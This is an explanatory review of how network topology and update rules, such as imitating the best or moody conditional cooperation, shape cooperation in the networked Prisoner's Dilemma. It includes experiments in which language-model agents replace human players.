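# Conditional cooperation and network structure among language-model agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

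## What are the game, the graphs and the strategies at issue?

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a graph models cooperation among people who deal repeatedly with the same few others. Each player is linked to a few neighbours and chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists have long asked whether the pattern of links changes how much the players cooperate. A newer question is whether the answer stays the same when the players are large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

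Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, suggested that network structure might not matter for people because they respond to what their neighbours did and ignore what their neighbours earned. Applying that idea to language models requires defining terms carefully, because "the game", "the graph" and "the effect of the graph" can each mean several things.

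### The game and its payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) gives the usual condition, T > R > P > S. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

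Many studies use a simpler form with two numbers, a cost c and a larger benefit b. A cooperator pays c to give the other player b, and a defector does nothing, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, set the cost at 10 points per neighbour and the benefit at 20, 40 or 60, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. A defector saves c whether or not the other player cooperates.

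Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, chose the weak Prisoner's Dilemma for a large experiment with people because it is the version most favourable to cooperation. In this version, a cooperator who faces a defector earns nothing (S = 0), and so does each of two defectors (P = 0). Defecting earns 3 more than cooperating against a cooperator, but no more against a defector.

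| Version | Both cooperate (R) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and cost | b − c | b | −c | 0 |
| Benefit and cost, b = 20, c = 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Weak | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A common strict version | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Rand and colleagues compare games that do not reduce to a benefit b and a cost c using the ratio (T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S), which equals b/c for games that do. The ratio is about 5.67 for the weak payoffs and about 2.33 for the strict version in the last row. By this measure, the weak game is almost as favorable to cooperators as the most favorable of Rand and colleagues' own games.

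### Play on a graph

On a graph, a player plays this game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The number of neighbours is the player's degree, k. With the weak payoffs, a player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 3 × 7 = 21 by cooperating and 3 × 10 = 30 by defecting. With b = 20 and c = 10, the same player earns 3 × 20 − 4 × 10 = 20 by cooperating and 3 × 20 = 60 by defecting.

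In the benefit-and-cost form, a player gains 40 points by defecting however many neighbours cooperate, whereas in the weak game the gain is 3 units for each cooperating neighbour. A player in the weak game therefore loses nothing by cooperating when all neighbours defect, and is most tempted to defect when all of them cooperate. In *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) identify this dependence on the number of cooperating neighbours as a difference from the standard public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

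In most of the experiments, a player makes one choice per round, which applies to all neighbours. Jung and Hoey call this the Broadcast model. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used it with people, as did Rand and colleagues. Two studies that repeated earlier human experiments with language models also used it: *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) and *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026). In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), each agent instead chooses a separate move for every neighbour.

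Between two players, tit-for-tat (repeat the partner's last move) rewards or punishes exactly the person who earned it, but a player who makes one move for all four neighbours cannot target any one of them. If she cooperated last round and now defects to punish the single defector, that neighbour loses 10 units, but each of the three cooperators also loses 7. She can only respond to the neighbourhood as a whole, and Rand and colleagues accept that this brings their game closer to a public goods game than to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

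Agents that choose a separate move for each neighbour can retaliate against a defector without punishing the others. If they attended only to their history with each neighbour, every link would be a separate two-player game, and the graph would only determine who plays whom. But Qiu's agents also receive a summary of how the whole neighbourhood behaved in the last round, so the links are not fully independent. *NetworkGames* therefore differs from the human experiments in its rules as well as its players.

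### The graphs

Graphs differ in several ways at once. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) studies average degree, the variance of degree, clustering and assortativity, which is the tendency of well-connected players to link to one another. Clustering, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other, matters most for what follows.

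A lattice is a regular grid. The largest of the human experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), placed 625 people on a 25 by 25 square whose opposite edges were joined, so that everybody had four neighbours. None of those four are neighbours of each other, so clustering is zero. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used a 13 by 13 square and also counted diagonal neighbours, which gives each person eight neighbours and clustering of about 0.43.

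In a ring, the players form a circle, and each is linked to the nearest k/2 players on either side. On a long ring, clustering is zero at k = 2 and one half at k = 4. Han and colleagues, who used rings, concede that the structure is peculiar because the average number of steps between two players grows in proportion to the size of the ring, while in more realistic networks it grows logarithmically or more slowly.

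A small-world graph starts from such a regular structure and rewires a fraction p of the links to random players. A few rewired links bring distant players close together and leave most of the clustering intact, but a high p destroys it. In a random graph (the Erdős–Rényi model), chance alone determines the links, and degrees vary moderately around the average. A large random graph with few links per player has almost no clustering.

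Scale-free graphs have many players with few links and a few hubs with very many. The standard way to build one is the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one by one and makes each newcomer more likely to link to players who already have many links. These graphs usually have low clustering. The heterogeneous network of Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues is scale-free, with 604 people who had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The theoretical baseline for all these graphs is the well-mixed population, in which every player is equally likely to meet every other.

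### Three contrasts under one name

A topology effect is a difference in cooperation caused by who is linked to whom, when the game and the players stay the same. Experimenters have looked for it using three comparisons.

The comparison of fixed with reshuffled neighbours keeps each player's neighbours the same all game in one condition and draws new ones every round in the other. The graph's degree and shape are the same in both. Reshuffling removes the players' shared history and, as Grujić, Fosco and colleagues observe of their own reshuffled rounds, the point of rewarding or punishing anybody. Researchers often treat the reshuffled condition as a well-mixed population and attribute any higher cooperation with fixed neighbours to network reciprocity, meaning extra cooperation that comes from playing with a limited set of neighbours. But ordinary reciprocity between two players could produce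 the same rise without any graph. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in pairs, with language models playing either a fixed partner or a changing one. In that study the fixed partner has memory and the changing partner does not, so memory and partner stability vary together.

To show whether hubs or shortcuts matter, an experiment has to compare two graph shapes with fixed neighbours on both and, ideally, the same average degree. Qiu's graphs come close, with 100 links among 50 agents on the regular graph and 96 on the scale-free one. The gap was wider in the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, where lattice players had four neighbours each and players on the heterogeneous network had an average of 3.13, by Rand and colleagues' count.

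Comparing few neighbours with many means changing k, the number of neighbours, on one kind of graph. Rand and colleagues did this on rings with k = 2, 4 and 6. A cooperator gives up points for every neighbour, so cooperating for one round takes 20 points at k = 2 and 60 at k = 6, even though b/c stays the same.

"Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation" and "static network structure can stabilize human cooperation" could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The first conclusion rests mainly on a comparison of network shapes. The second rests on a comparison of fixed and reshuffled neighbours, and on the size of k relative to b/c.

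### Imitating, responding and moodiness

In the earlier example of the square lattice with the weak payoffs, the player cooperated last round, as did three of her four neighbours, and she earned 21. Her next move depends on her strategy.

Suppose she follows the rule "imitate the best", which means she copies the neighbour who earned most, provided that neighbour earned more than she did. If the one defector among her neighbours had three cooperating neighbours, he earned 30. No cooperator can earn more than 28, so she switches to defection. If he had only two, he earned 20, and if one of her cooperating neighbours had four cooperating neighbours and earned 28, she keeps cooperating. Her neighbours made the same moves in both cases, but their earnings also depended on the choices of players two steps away from her, which she never observed.

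A conditional cooperator is more likely to cooperate when more of the others cooperated in the previous round. Three out of four is a high share, so she will probably cooperate. The earnings of 30 or 28 do not affect her choice.

A moody conditional cooperator's response also depends on their own last move. The name comes from Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, who found that people with the same number of cooperating neighbours behaved differently depending on whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. In the lines that Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues fitted to their lattice data, a player with three of four neighbours cooperating has about a 55 per cent chance of cooperating after having cooperated, and about 24 per cent after having defected. Such a rule is a response function, which gives the probability of cooperating based on the share of neighbours who cooperated and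 the player's own last move. The function is flat for a player who nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects.

### What a language-model agent is

A large language model takes in a text and produces a continuation. Researchers make it a player by writing a script that describes the state of the game in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, and reads a move from the reply.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues based their opening prompt closely on the tutorial of the 2012 experiment, including the payoff table, the example in which three of four neighbours cooperate, and the goal of maximising one's own earnings. They called cooperation GREEN and defection BROWN to make the model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and answer from familiarity with it. They also told the model that its neighbours were human, and they report that this changed its behaviour substantially.

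In later rounds the prompt lists each neighbour's choice and earnings from the previous round only, then the agent's own, and asks for a new choice. It rescales neighbours' earnings to the agent's own number of links, so if a neighbour with two links earned 10, an agent with five links sees 25. The model replies with a colour and its reasoning in separate fields, and the script extracts the colour and computes everyone's payoffs. After ten unreadable replies the script would enter GREEN, the cooperative choice, which would overstate the model's cooperation, but this did not happen with the version of Llama 4 used in the main runs. Because agents see both actions and earnings, the design allows imitation, and a model that ignores earnings does so despite having been shown them.

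Other prompts differ in ways that could matter. Han and colleagues name the game, ask the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory, and accept a single letter, C or D, as the move. Qiu assigns each agent a personality type and gives it its history with the particular neighbour. Qiu also samples the model's replies with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation one time and defection another. Researchers can therefore estimate a language model's response function as they would a person's, by counting how often it cooperates after each combination of its neighbours' moves and its own.

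## Why does the graph matter when players copy successful neighbours?

In a well-mixed population, everyone meets the same mix of cooperators and defectors, and defectors earn more from it. If players copy whoever earns more, cooperators eventually disappear. The idea that a graph could prevent this goes back to *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (Nowak and May, 1992), which put the game on a square grid.

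### How a block of cooperators survives

Nowak and May's players have no memory and follow the rule "imitate the best". The grid below applies this rule to the weak payoffs from the previous section (7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 otherwise). It shows nine cooperators (C) in a large population of defectors (D), where each player has eight neighbours. The numbers are each player's earnings for one round.

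| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D 10 | D 20 | D 30 | D 20 | D 10 |
| D 20 | C 21 | C 35 | C 21 | D 20 |
| D 30 | C 35 | C 56 | C 35 | D 30 |
| D 20 | C 21 | C 35 | C 21 | D 20 |
| D 10 | D 20 | D 30 | D 20 | D 10 |

The defector facing the middle of a side exploited three cooperators and earned 30, but it borders a cooperator that earned 35, so it switches to cooperation. The defector diagonally outside a corner earned 10 and also switches, because its highest-earning neighbour is the corner cooperator, with 21. The corner cooperators earned less than some of the defectors beside them, but they keep cooperating because they also border the central player, who earned 56. After one round, the block has grown from nine cooperators to 25. A lone cooperator earns nothing while each of its neighbours earns 10, so it switches to defection after one round.

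Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, calculates how much temptation such a block can withstand. With the reward for mutual cooperation at 7, the block of nine grows in every direction if the temptation is below 10.5. Between 10.5 and about 11.7, it grows along its sides but not at its corners. From there up to about 18.7 it keeps its size, and above that it disappears in two rounds. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used a temptation of 10 and eight neighbours in their experiment with people, so cooperation could have spread from a single block of nine if the participants had imitated the best earner.

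Blocks of defectors can also grow, and in a narrow range of temptation values, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors both grow. Defectors then gain ground at corners and lose it along straight edges, and the pattern never settles. In the original version, where each player also plays against itself, this happens when the temptation is between 1.8 and 2 times the reward. May reports in *Necessity and Chance* that the share of cooperators hovers around 31.8 per cent from almost any starting arrangement. Without self-play, the range is 1.6 to 1.67 and the share is about 30 per cent.

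### Copying with some noise: the Fermi rule

Imitating the best is an all-or-nothing rule, in which a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of fifty. Many later models use the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics with the same shape. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's move with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/K)),

where Δ is the neighbour's earnings minus the player's own and K is the amount of noise. Plotted against Δ, the probability is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the two earned the same.

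Suppose the defector with 30 in the grid picks the cooperator with 35, so that Δ = 5. The defector copies the cooperator with a probability of 99 per cent when K = 1, 73 per cent when K = 5, and 52 per cent, barely above chance, when K = 50. Players can also mistakenly copy a neighbour with a lower score. At K = 5, the cooperator with 35 would copy the defector with 30 about 27 per cent of the time.

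### The rule b/c > k

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a general condition for cooperation to spread, which simulations on a grid do not. In the benefit-and-cost form of the game, selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than k, the number of neighbours each player has.

They derived it for "death–birth" updating. One randomly chosen player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. In a social setting, this means that a player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy a successful neighbour. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection.

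Strategies spread only to adjacent sites, so cooperators tend to have cooperators around them. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, when selection is weak, a cooperator next to the empty site has on average exactly one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a defector next to the site has. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, but the cooperator also loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its payoff therefore differs from the defector's by b − ck, which is positive only if b/c > k.

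Suppose that k = 4 and c = 1, and that the defector has one cooperator among its three other neighbours while the cooperator has two. If b = 3, the cooperator earns 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, less than the defector's 3. If b = 5, the cooperator earns 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, more than the defector's 5. The graph is the same in both cases, but it helps the cooperator enough to earn more than the defector only when b = 5.

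The advantage is small even then. In their simulations Ohtsuki and colleagues set w at 0.01, which turns payoffs of 6 and 5 into fitnesses of 1.05 and 1.04. If only these two competed for the site, the cooperator would win it 50.2 per cent of the time. "Favours" here means only that the strategy of a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the whole population of N players. With 100 players, that is a chance above 1 per cent. The inequality therefore cannot be used to predict how many people in a laboratory will be cooperating after fifty rounds, although Ohtsuki and colleagues did suggest testing the idea with people, and Rand and colleagues later did so on rings.

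The derivation assumes weak selection, a population much larger than k, and the same number of neighbours for every player. In simulations, the rule also held approximately on random and scale-free graphs, with k as the average degree, though less well when that average was 10. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) later extended this kind of result in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* to graphs with links of unequal strength, provided that each player's link strengths add up to the same total. An "effective degree" then captures the graph's influence.

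The rule for updating strategies matters as much as the graph. If a randomly chosen player may also keep its own strategy when it compares itself with its neighbours, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, so a ratio of 5 is no longer enough at k = 4. If a player is instead chosen to reproduce in proportion to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. Under this rule, a cooperator competes directly with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also benefits from the cooperator it is competing with, so both receive the same benefits and only the cooperator bears the cost.

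### Hubs

The b/c > k rule gives no advantage to hubs, since a scale-free graph needs at least as high a b/c as a regular graph with the same average degree. The expectation that hubs promote cooperation comes from *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (Santos and Pacheco, 2005). On Barabási–Albert graphs, each player compared its total earnings with those of a random neighbour and copied a higher earner with a probability that rose with the gap. Cooperation came to dominate across the whole range of temptation values they studied.

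Hubs play so many games that their total payoffs are large whether they cooperate or defect. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. With the weak payoffs, it earns 56. A defecting neighbour with three links, two of them to cooperators, earns 20, so it is likely to copy the hub. Each defector that switches adds 7 to the hub's earnings, which makes other neighbours more likely to copy it. A defecting hub in the same position starts higher, at 80, but as its neighbours copy it, it runs out of cooperators to exploit. Its income falls towards zero, and a well-connected cooperator nearby can overtake it.

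The cooperating hub earns more than its defecting neighbour only if payoffs are added up over all links. Dividing by the number of links turns the hub's 56 into 3.5 and the neighbour's 20 into 6.7, so the hub now has a reason to switch instead. Averaging removes the extra income that hubs get from having more links, and with it most of the advantage of a scale-free graph. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues showed their language-model agents rescaled earnings, which are in effect averages, so even agents that copied top earners would have had little reason to follow a hub.

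The strength of selection matters too. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) points out that Santos and Pacheco assumed strong selection, in which the game alone determines fitness. If the game's weight in fitness, w, were only 0.01, payoffs of 56 and 20 would give much closer fitnesses of 1.55 and 1.19.

### Changing the game or the rule

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) showed in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* that a graph can also reduce cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In Doebeli and Hauert (2005), *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, both players get b if anybody shovels, and the shovellers share the cost c. With b =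 3 and c = 2, two cooperators get 2 each, a lone cooperator gets 1 while the defector gets 3, and two defectors get nothing.

In the Snowdrift game, the best move is the opposite of the other player's, so cooperators do well when they are rare. In a well-mixed population their share settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), which is one half in this example. Hauert and Doebeli found lower shares on a lattice, where cooperators died out at high costs. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, shows that cooperators form compact blocks in the Prisoner's Dilemma but thin filaments in the Snowdrift game, which leave them exposed to defectors.

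A year later, Sysi-Aho and coworkers repeated the Snowdrift study and found that cooperation survived even at high costs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, reproduced both results and traced the disagreement to the update rule. Hauert and Doebeli's players copied higher earners, whereas Sysi-Aho's used best response, occasionally switching to the move that would earn them the most against their neighbours' last moves.

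In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, the effect of spatial structure on cooperation depends on the update rule. Doebeli and Hauert call it an "unambiguous conclusion" that spatial structure promotes cooperation in this game, but systematic simulations in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) contradicted the belief that the effect survives a change of rule. According to the 2009 paper, the effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma is significant only when players imitate the best. Under the "replicator" rule, a player compares its earnings with those of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) reports that this rule leads to full defection on the square lattice.

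The grid of nine cooperators suggests why. A defector with 30 that picks the cooperator with 35 no longer switches for certain, but with a probability of about 6 per cent, because the gap is 5 out of a possible 80. The edge of the block therefore advances unevenly, and Nowak notes that irregular boundaries favour defectors. The two camps also measure different things. Doebeli and Hauert ask whether cooperators can persist at all, and according to EvoLudo they can when the cost is low enough relative to the benefit. Roca and colleagues average over a wide range of payoffs, of which that low-cost region is a small part. Under noisy copying, then, the graph helps cooperators only in a narrow range of games.

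Clustering matters as well. When Roca and colleagues compared lattices with random graphs of the same degree, they found marked differences in cooperation at eight neighbours but not at four, where the lattice has no clustering. Even players who consistently copied successful neighbours might therefore have cooperated about as much on the four-neighbour lattice used by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues as on a random graph where each player had four neighbours.

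Under best response, Roca and colleagues found practically the same final levels of cooperation on graphs as in a well-mixed population. They tried lattices, small-world graphs, two kinds of random graph and two kinds of scale-free graph, starting with half the players cooperating. This is expected for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best response to any neighbourhood. The result is more informative for the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt, where the best response depends on what the neighbours do.

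The one clear exception also came from the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if enough others cooperate. In one example, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 0.2 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.6 for cooperating against a defector. A player should therefore cooperate if more than three sevenths of its neighbours do, which means at least four out of eight. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, everybody is below this threshold and cooperation collapses. On a lattice, some patches have more cooperators than average by chance. A defector on a straight border of such a patch has only three cooperating neighbours and keeps defecting, but a defector beside a step in the border has four and switches to cooperating, which moves the step along the border. In the run that Roca and colleagues illustrate, cooperators eventually took over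 the whole lattice.

The graph can still matter when players ignore others' payoffs, as these Stag Hunt players do. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mechanisms that led people to expect a topology effect all depend on comparing payoffs. The corner cooperator in the grid keeps cooperating because it can see that the player at the centre earned 56, and players copy the hub because its total is large. A neighbour's earnings also depend on the moves of its own neighbours, so players two steps away have an influence. With eight neighbours each, the next move of a player who imitates the best depends on the current moves of 25 players, compared with nine for a player who responds only to its neighbours' actions and its own.

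## When does conditional cooperation make the graph irrelevant?

Conditional cooperators respond to their neighbors' cooperation without comparing payoffs. Whether the graph affects how much they cooperate depends on the shape of that response. With the response that researchers have fitted to people's behavior, average cooperation is almost the same on very different large graphs. With other responses that are just as conditional, one graph can end in full cooperation and another in none.

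### A model of moody players

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe moody conditional cooperators with four numbers. If c is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the player now cooperates with probability

d + γc after cooperating, and

a + βc after defecting.

The values d = 0.38, γ = 0.62, a = 0.15 and β = −0.1 come from the lattice experiment with people by Grujić and colleagues. With these values, a player who has just cooperated does so again with a probability of 38 per cent if no neighbour cooperated, 69 per cent if half did and 100 per cent if all did. A player who has just defected cooperates with a probability that falls from 15 per cent if no neighbour cooperated to 5 per cent if all did.

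This rule does not include the payoffs. They presumably influenced the people whose behaviour produced the four numbers, but nobody knows how those numbers would change if the temptation payoff were higher, so the model cannot predict the effect of changing the game.

### The average in a well-mixed population

A mean-field calculation replaces each player's own neighbourhood by the population average. Suppose all players are moody and a share x of them cooperated in the last round. Everybody then faces c = x, and the share who cooperate in the next round is

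next x = x(d + γx) + (1 − x)(a + βx).

The first term counts the cooperators who continue, and the second counts the defectors who switch. With the fitted values this becomes 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x². Cooperation stays constant when this equals x, which means that

0.72x² − 0.87x + 0.15 = 0.

The two solutions are x = 0.208 and x = 1. The lower one is stable because a small deviation from it shrinks to 43 per cent of its size in each round. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators falls to 49, 38, 31, 26 and 23 per cent in the next five rounds and settles near 21. Full cooperation is a solution because d + γ = 1 and a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never defects. It is unstable, however, because a few defections grow by a factor of about 1.57 per round at first.

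The full model of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also has "mostly cooperators", who cooperate 80 per cent of the time whatever the others do, and "mostly defectors", who cooperate 20 per cent of the time. The average c then combines the three groups, and moody players settle at

P = (a + βc) / (1 + a − d − (γ − β)c).

Solving the two equations together gives a cooperation rate of about 24 per cent when 5.3 per cent of players are mostly cooperators, 58.6 per cent are mostly defectors and the rest are moody conditional cooperators.

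### The same average on every graph

The mean-field calculation contains no graph, so it could easily be wrong for players who each see only a few others. To check, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice, a random graph and a scale-free graph, varying the shares of the three types and averaging over 200 runs. The plots of average cooperation for the three graphs were indistinguishable, and the mean-field solution matched them closely.

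*Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* (2017) reports a similar result for moody players on scale-free and random graphs. Its simulations began with cooperators only at nodes with one particular number of links, but this graph-dependent start had little influence on the outcome.

In a separate set of runs by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, with slightly different parameters, cooperation started at 59 per cent and fell along a slightly different path on each graph. Population size also affected the path, and with 10,000 players all the curves were close to the mean-field one.

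Payoffs differed much more between graphs than average cooperation did. Over 10,000 rounds, a player's average earnings per neighbour depend mainly on how many of the neighbours are mostly cooperators, mostly defectors or moody. A lattice with eight neighbours per player allows only a limited number of combinations, so earnings cluster around a few values. In a scale-free graph, the number of links varies widely between players, so many more combinations are possible. Who earns what therefore depends on the graph even though average cooperation does not, and players who copied high earners would have differences in earnings to respond to.

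### Why it works

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that the graph is irrelevant because people ignore relative payoffs. A short derivation, not in their paper, gives a more exact condition.

Let s be 1 if a player cooperated in the last round and 0 if not. A single formula then covers both halves of the moody rule:

probability of cooperating = a + (d − a)s + βc + (γ − β)sc.

Now average over all players on a regular graph, where everybody has k neighbours. The average of s is x. The average of c is also x, because each player appears in exactly k neighbourhoods and counts for 1/k in each. The expected share of cooperators in the next round is therefore

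next x = a + (d − a + β)x + (γ − β) × (average of sc).

Only the last term depends on the graph. The product sc is large when cooperators have cooperating neighbours, and on a regular graph its average is the share of links on which both players cooperated. In a large well-mixed population that share is x², which recovers the mean-field equation. On a graph the share can be higher if cooperators cluster.

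If the slopes γ and β are equal, the term vanishes and expected cooperation is the same on every regular graph, however strongly players respond to their neighbours and however much cooperators cluster. This holds even if the levels d and a differ, so players can still be moody.

The slopes fitted to people differ widely, by 0.72. If 40 per cent of players cooperate and their positions are random, the average of sc is 0.16, and the formula predicts 32 per cent cooperation in the next round. If the cooperators sit together in a few large blocks, almost all their neighbours cooperate, the average is close to 0.40, and the prediction is 49 per cent. The graph would therefore affect cooperation among moody players if the cooperators formed such blocks.

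Players form few clusters of cooperators because their average response to their neighbours is weak. At the steady state, the 21 per cent of players who just cooperated respond with a slope of 0.62, and the 79 per cent who just defected respond with a slope of −0.1. These responses largely cancel, leaving an average slope of 0.05. If every player had ten percentage points more cooperating neighbours, cooperation in the next round would rise by only half a percentage point.

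Moody players still respond only weakly to their neighbours over longer periods. In the formula for P, a moody player cooperates 19 per cent of the time if its neighbours never cooperate, 24 per cent if half of them always do, and 36 per cent if four fifths always do. Neighbours therefore do little to make each other alike. A rough estimate that counts only correlations between direct neighbours puts the graph's effect on the steady level of cooperation at about 0.4 percentage points with four neighbours and 0.2 with eight. Differences this small would be hard to see in the simulations' colour plots.

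### Very few neighbours

The same rule gives a very different result in pairs. Grujić and colleagues, in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, derived the long-run behaviour of two moody players who meet only each other. They also fitted the rule to the second of two lattice experiments, where people who had just defected cooperated with a probability of 21 per cent. If they had just cooperated, the probability rose from 34 per cent when no neighbours cooperated to 98 per cent when all of them did.

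Their formula gives 67 per cent cooperation in a fixed pair with these values. The mean-field equation gives 31 per cent for a large well-mixed population of the same players. Once both members of a pair cooperate, they have a 96 per cent chance of both cooperating again, so mutual cooperation lasts for 25 rounds on average. A player with eight neighbours almost never sees all of them cooperate at once, so it rarely reaches the highest cooperation probability on the response line. The extra cooperation in pairs comes entirely from the sc term, and the players do not take payoffs into account.

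This agrees with what is known about mean-field calculations in general. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues, 2010) compared them with simulations of processes such as the spread of an infection on 21 real networks. Mean-field calculations assume that the states of neighbours are independent. This is nearly true if the neighbours have many other neighbours, since any one player then has little influence on them. The assumption fails on graphs where players with few links are mostly linked to each other. The mean-field result therefore suits the experiments on graphs with four or eight neighbours much better than it suits a ring with k = 2.

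### Unequal numbers of neighbours

On a scale-free graph, the average of c need not equal x. If a hub has 16 neighbours with two links each, it makes up half of each neighbour's neighbourhood, so its move counts eight times as much in the average as the move of a player on a regular graph. The move of a player whose only two links go to hubs with 16 links each counts one eighth as much as on a regular graph. If hubs cooperate more than other players, then on average players see more cooperation among their neighbours than there is in the population as a whole.

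Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel studied an extreme case in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*. In the voter model, a player copies the current state of a random neighbour, so it cooperates with probability c, the share of its neighbours that cooperate. The expected share of cooperators stays constant on a regular graph. When degrees are unequal, the conserved quantity is instead an average that weights each player by its number of links. When Suchecki and colleagues gave one opinion to the better-connected half of a scale-free network and the opposite opinion to the rest, the population moved quickly towards the better-connected half's opinion.

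This advantage lasts only because voters copy their neighbours fully. Suppose instead that players cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.5c, regardless of their own previous moves. Any difference in expected cooperation between hubs and other players then shrinks by at least half every round, and all players settle at 20 per cent cooperation on any graph. The hubs' starting moves affect the first few rounds but not the final level.

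If players differed permanently and mostly cooperators occupied the hubs, the hubs' neighbours would keep seeing more cooperation than the rest of the population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' calculation cannot represent this because it describes each type only by its share of the population.

The rule must also depend on the share of neighbours who cooperate, not the number. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) treats the influence of neighbours as a small correction to what players would do anyway. To a first approximation, average cooperation is the same on every network if players respond to the share of cooperating neighbours, but rises with the average number of links per player if they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours.

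Suppose each cooperating neighbour adds 5 percentage points to a base 10 per cent probability of cooperating. Cooperation then settles at 12.5 per cent with four neighbours and 16.7 per cent with eight. Mittal and colleagues point out that the experiment by Grujić and colleagues cannot show whether people respond to the number or the proportion of cooperating neighbours, because everybody on that lattice had eight neighbours.

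### Conditional, but not linear

All the rules so far are linear. A conditional cooperator may instead have a threshold, such as "cooperate if at least half my neighbours did". The table compares expected cooperation in the next round under this threshold rule and under the linear rule 0.1 + 0.5c. It uses a constructed example that starts with 40 per cent cooperators in random positions.

| Neighbours per player | Linear rule | Threshold rule |
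|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 30% | 64% |
| 4 | 30% | 52% |
| 8 | 30% | 41% |
| Everybody else (large complete graph) | 30% | 0% |

On the large complete graph, where every player is linked to every other, each player sees about 40 per cent cooperation, which is below the threshold, so all of them defect. On the ring, one cooperating neighbour out of two is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent. Cooperation in a small neighbourhood often differs from the population average by chance. Differences above and below the average cancel out under the linear rule but not under a threshold.

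The gap then widens. On the ring, cooperation rises to 78 per cent in the second round and 87 per cent in the third, and eventually everybody cooperates, while the complete graph stays at zero. Whether the ring helps cooperation depends on the exact threshold. If players require more than half of their neighbours to cooperate, both neighbours on the ring must do so, and cooperation there falls to 16 per cent in the next round and then dies out.

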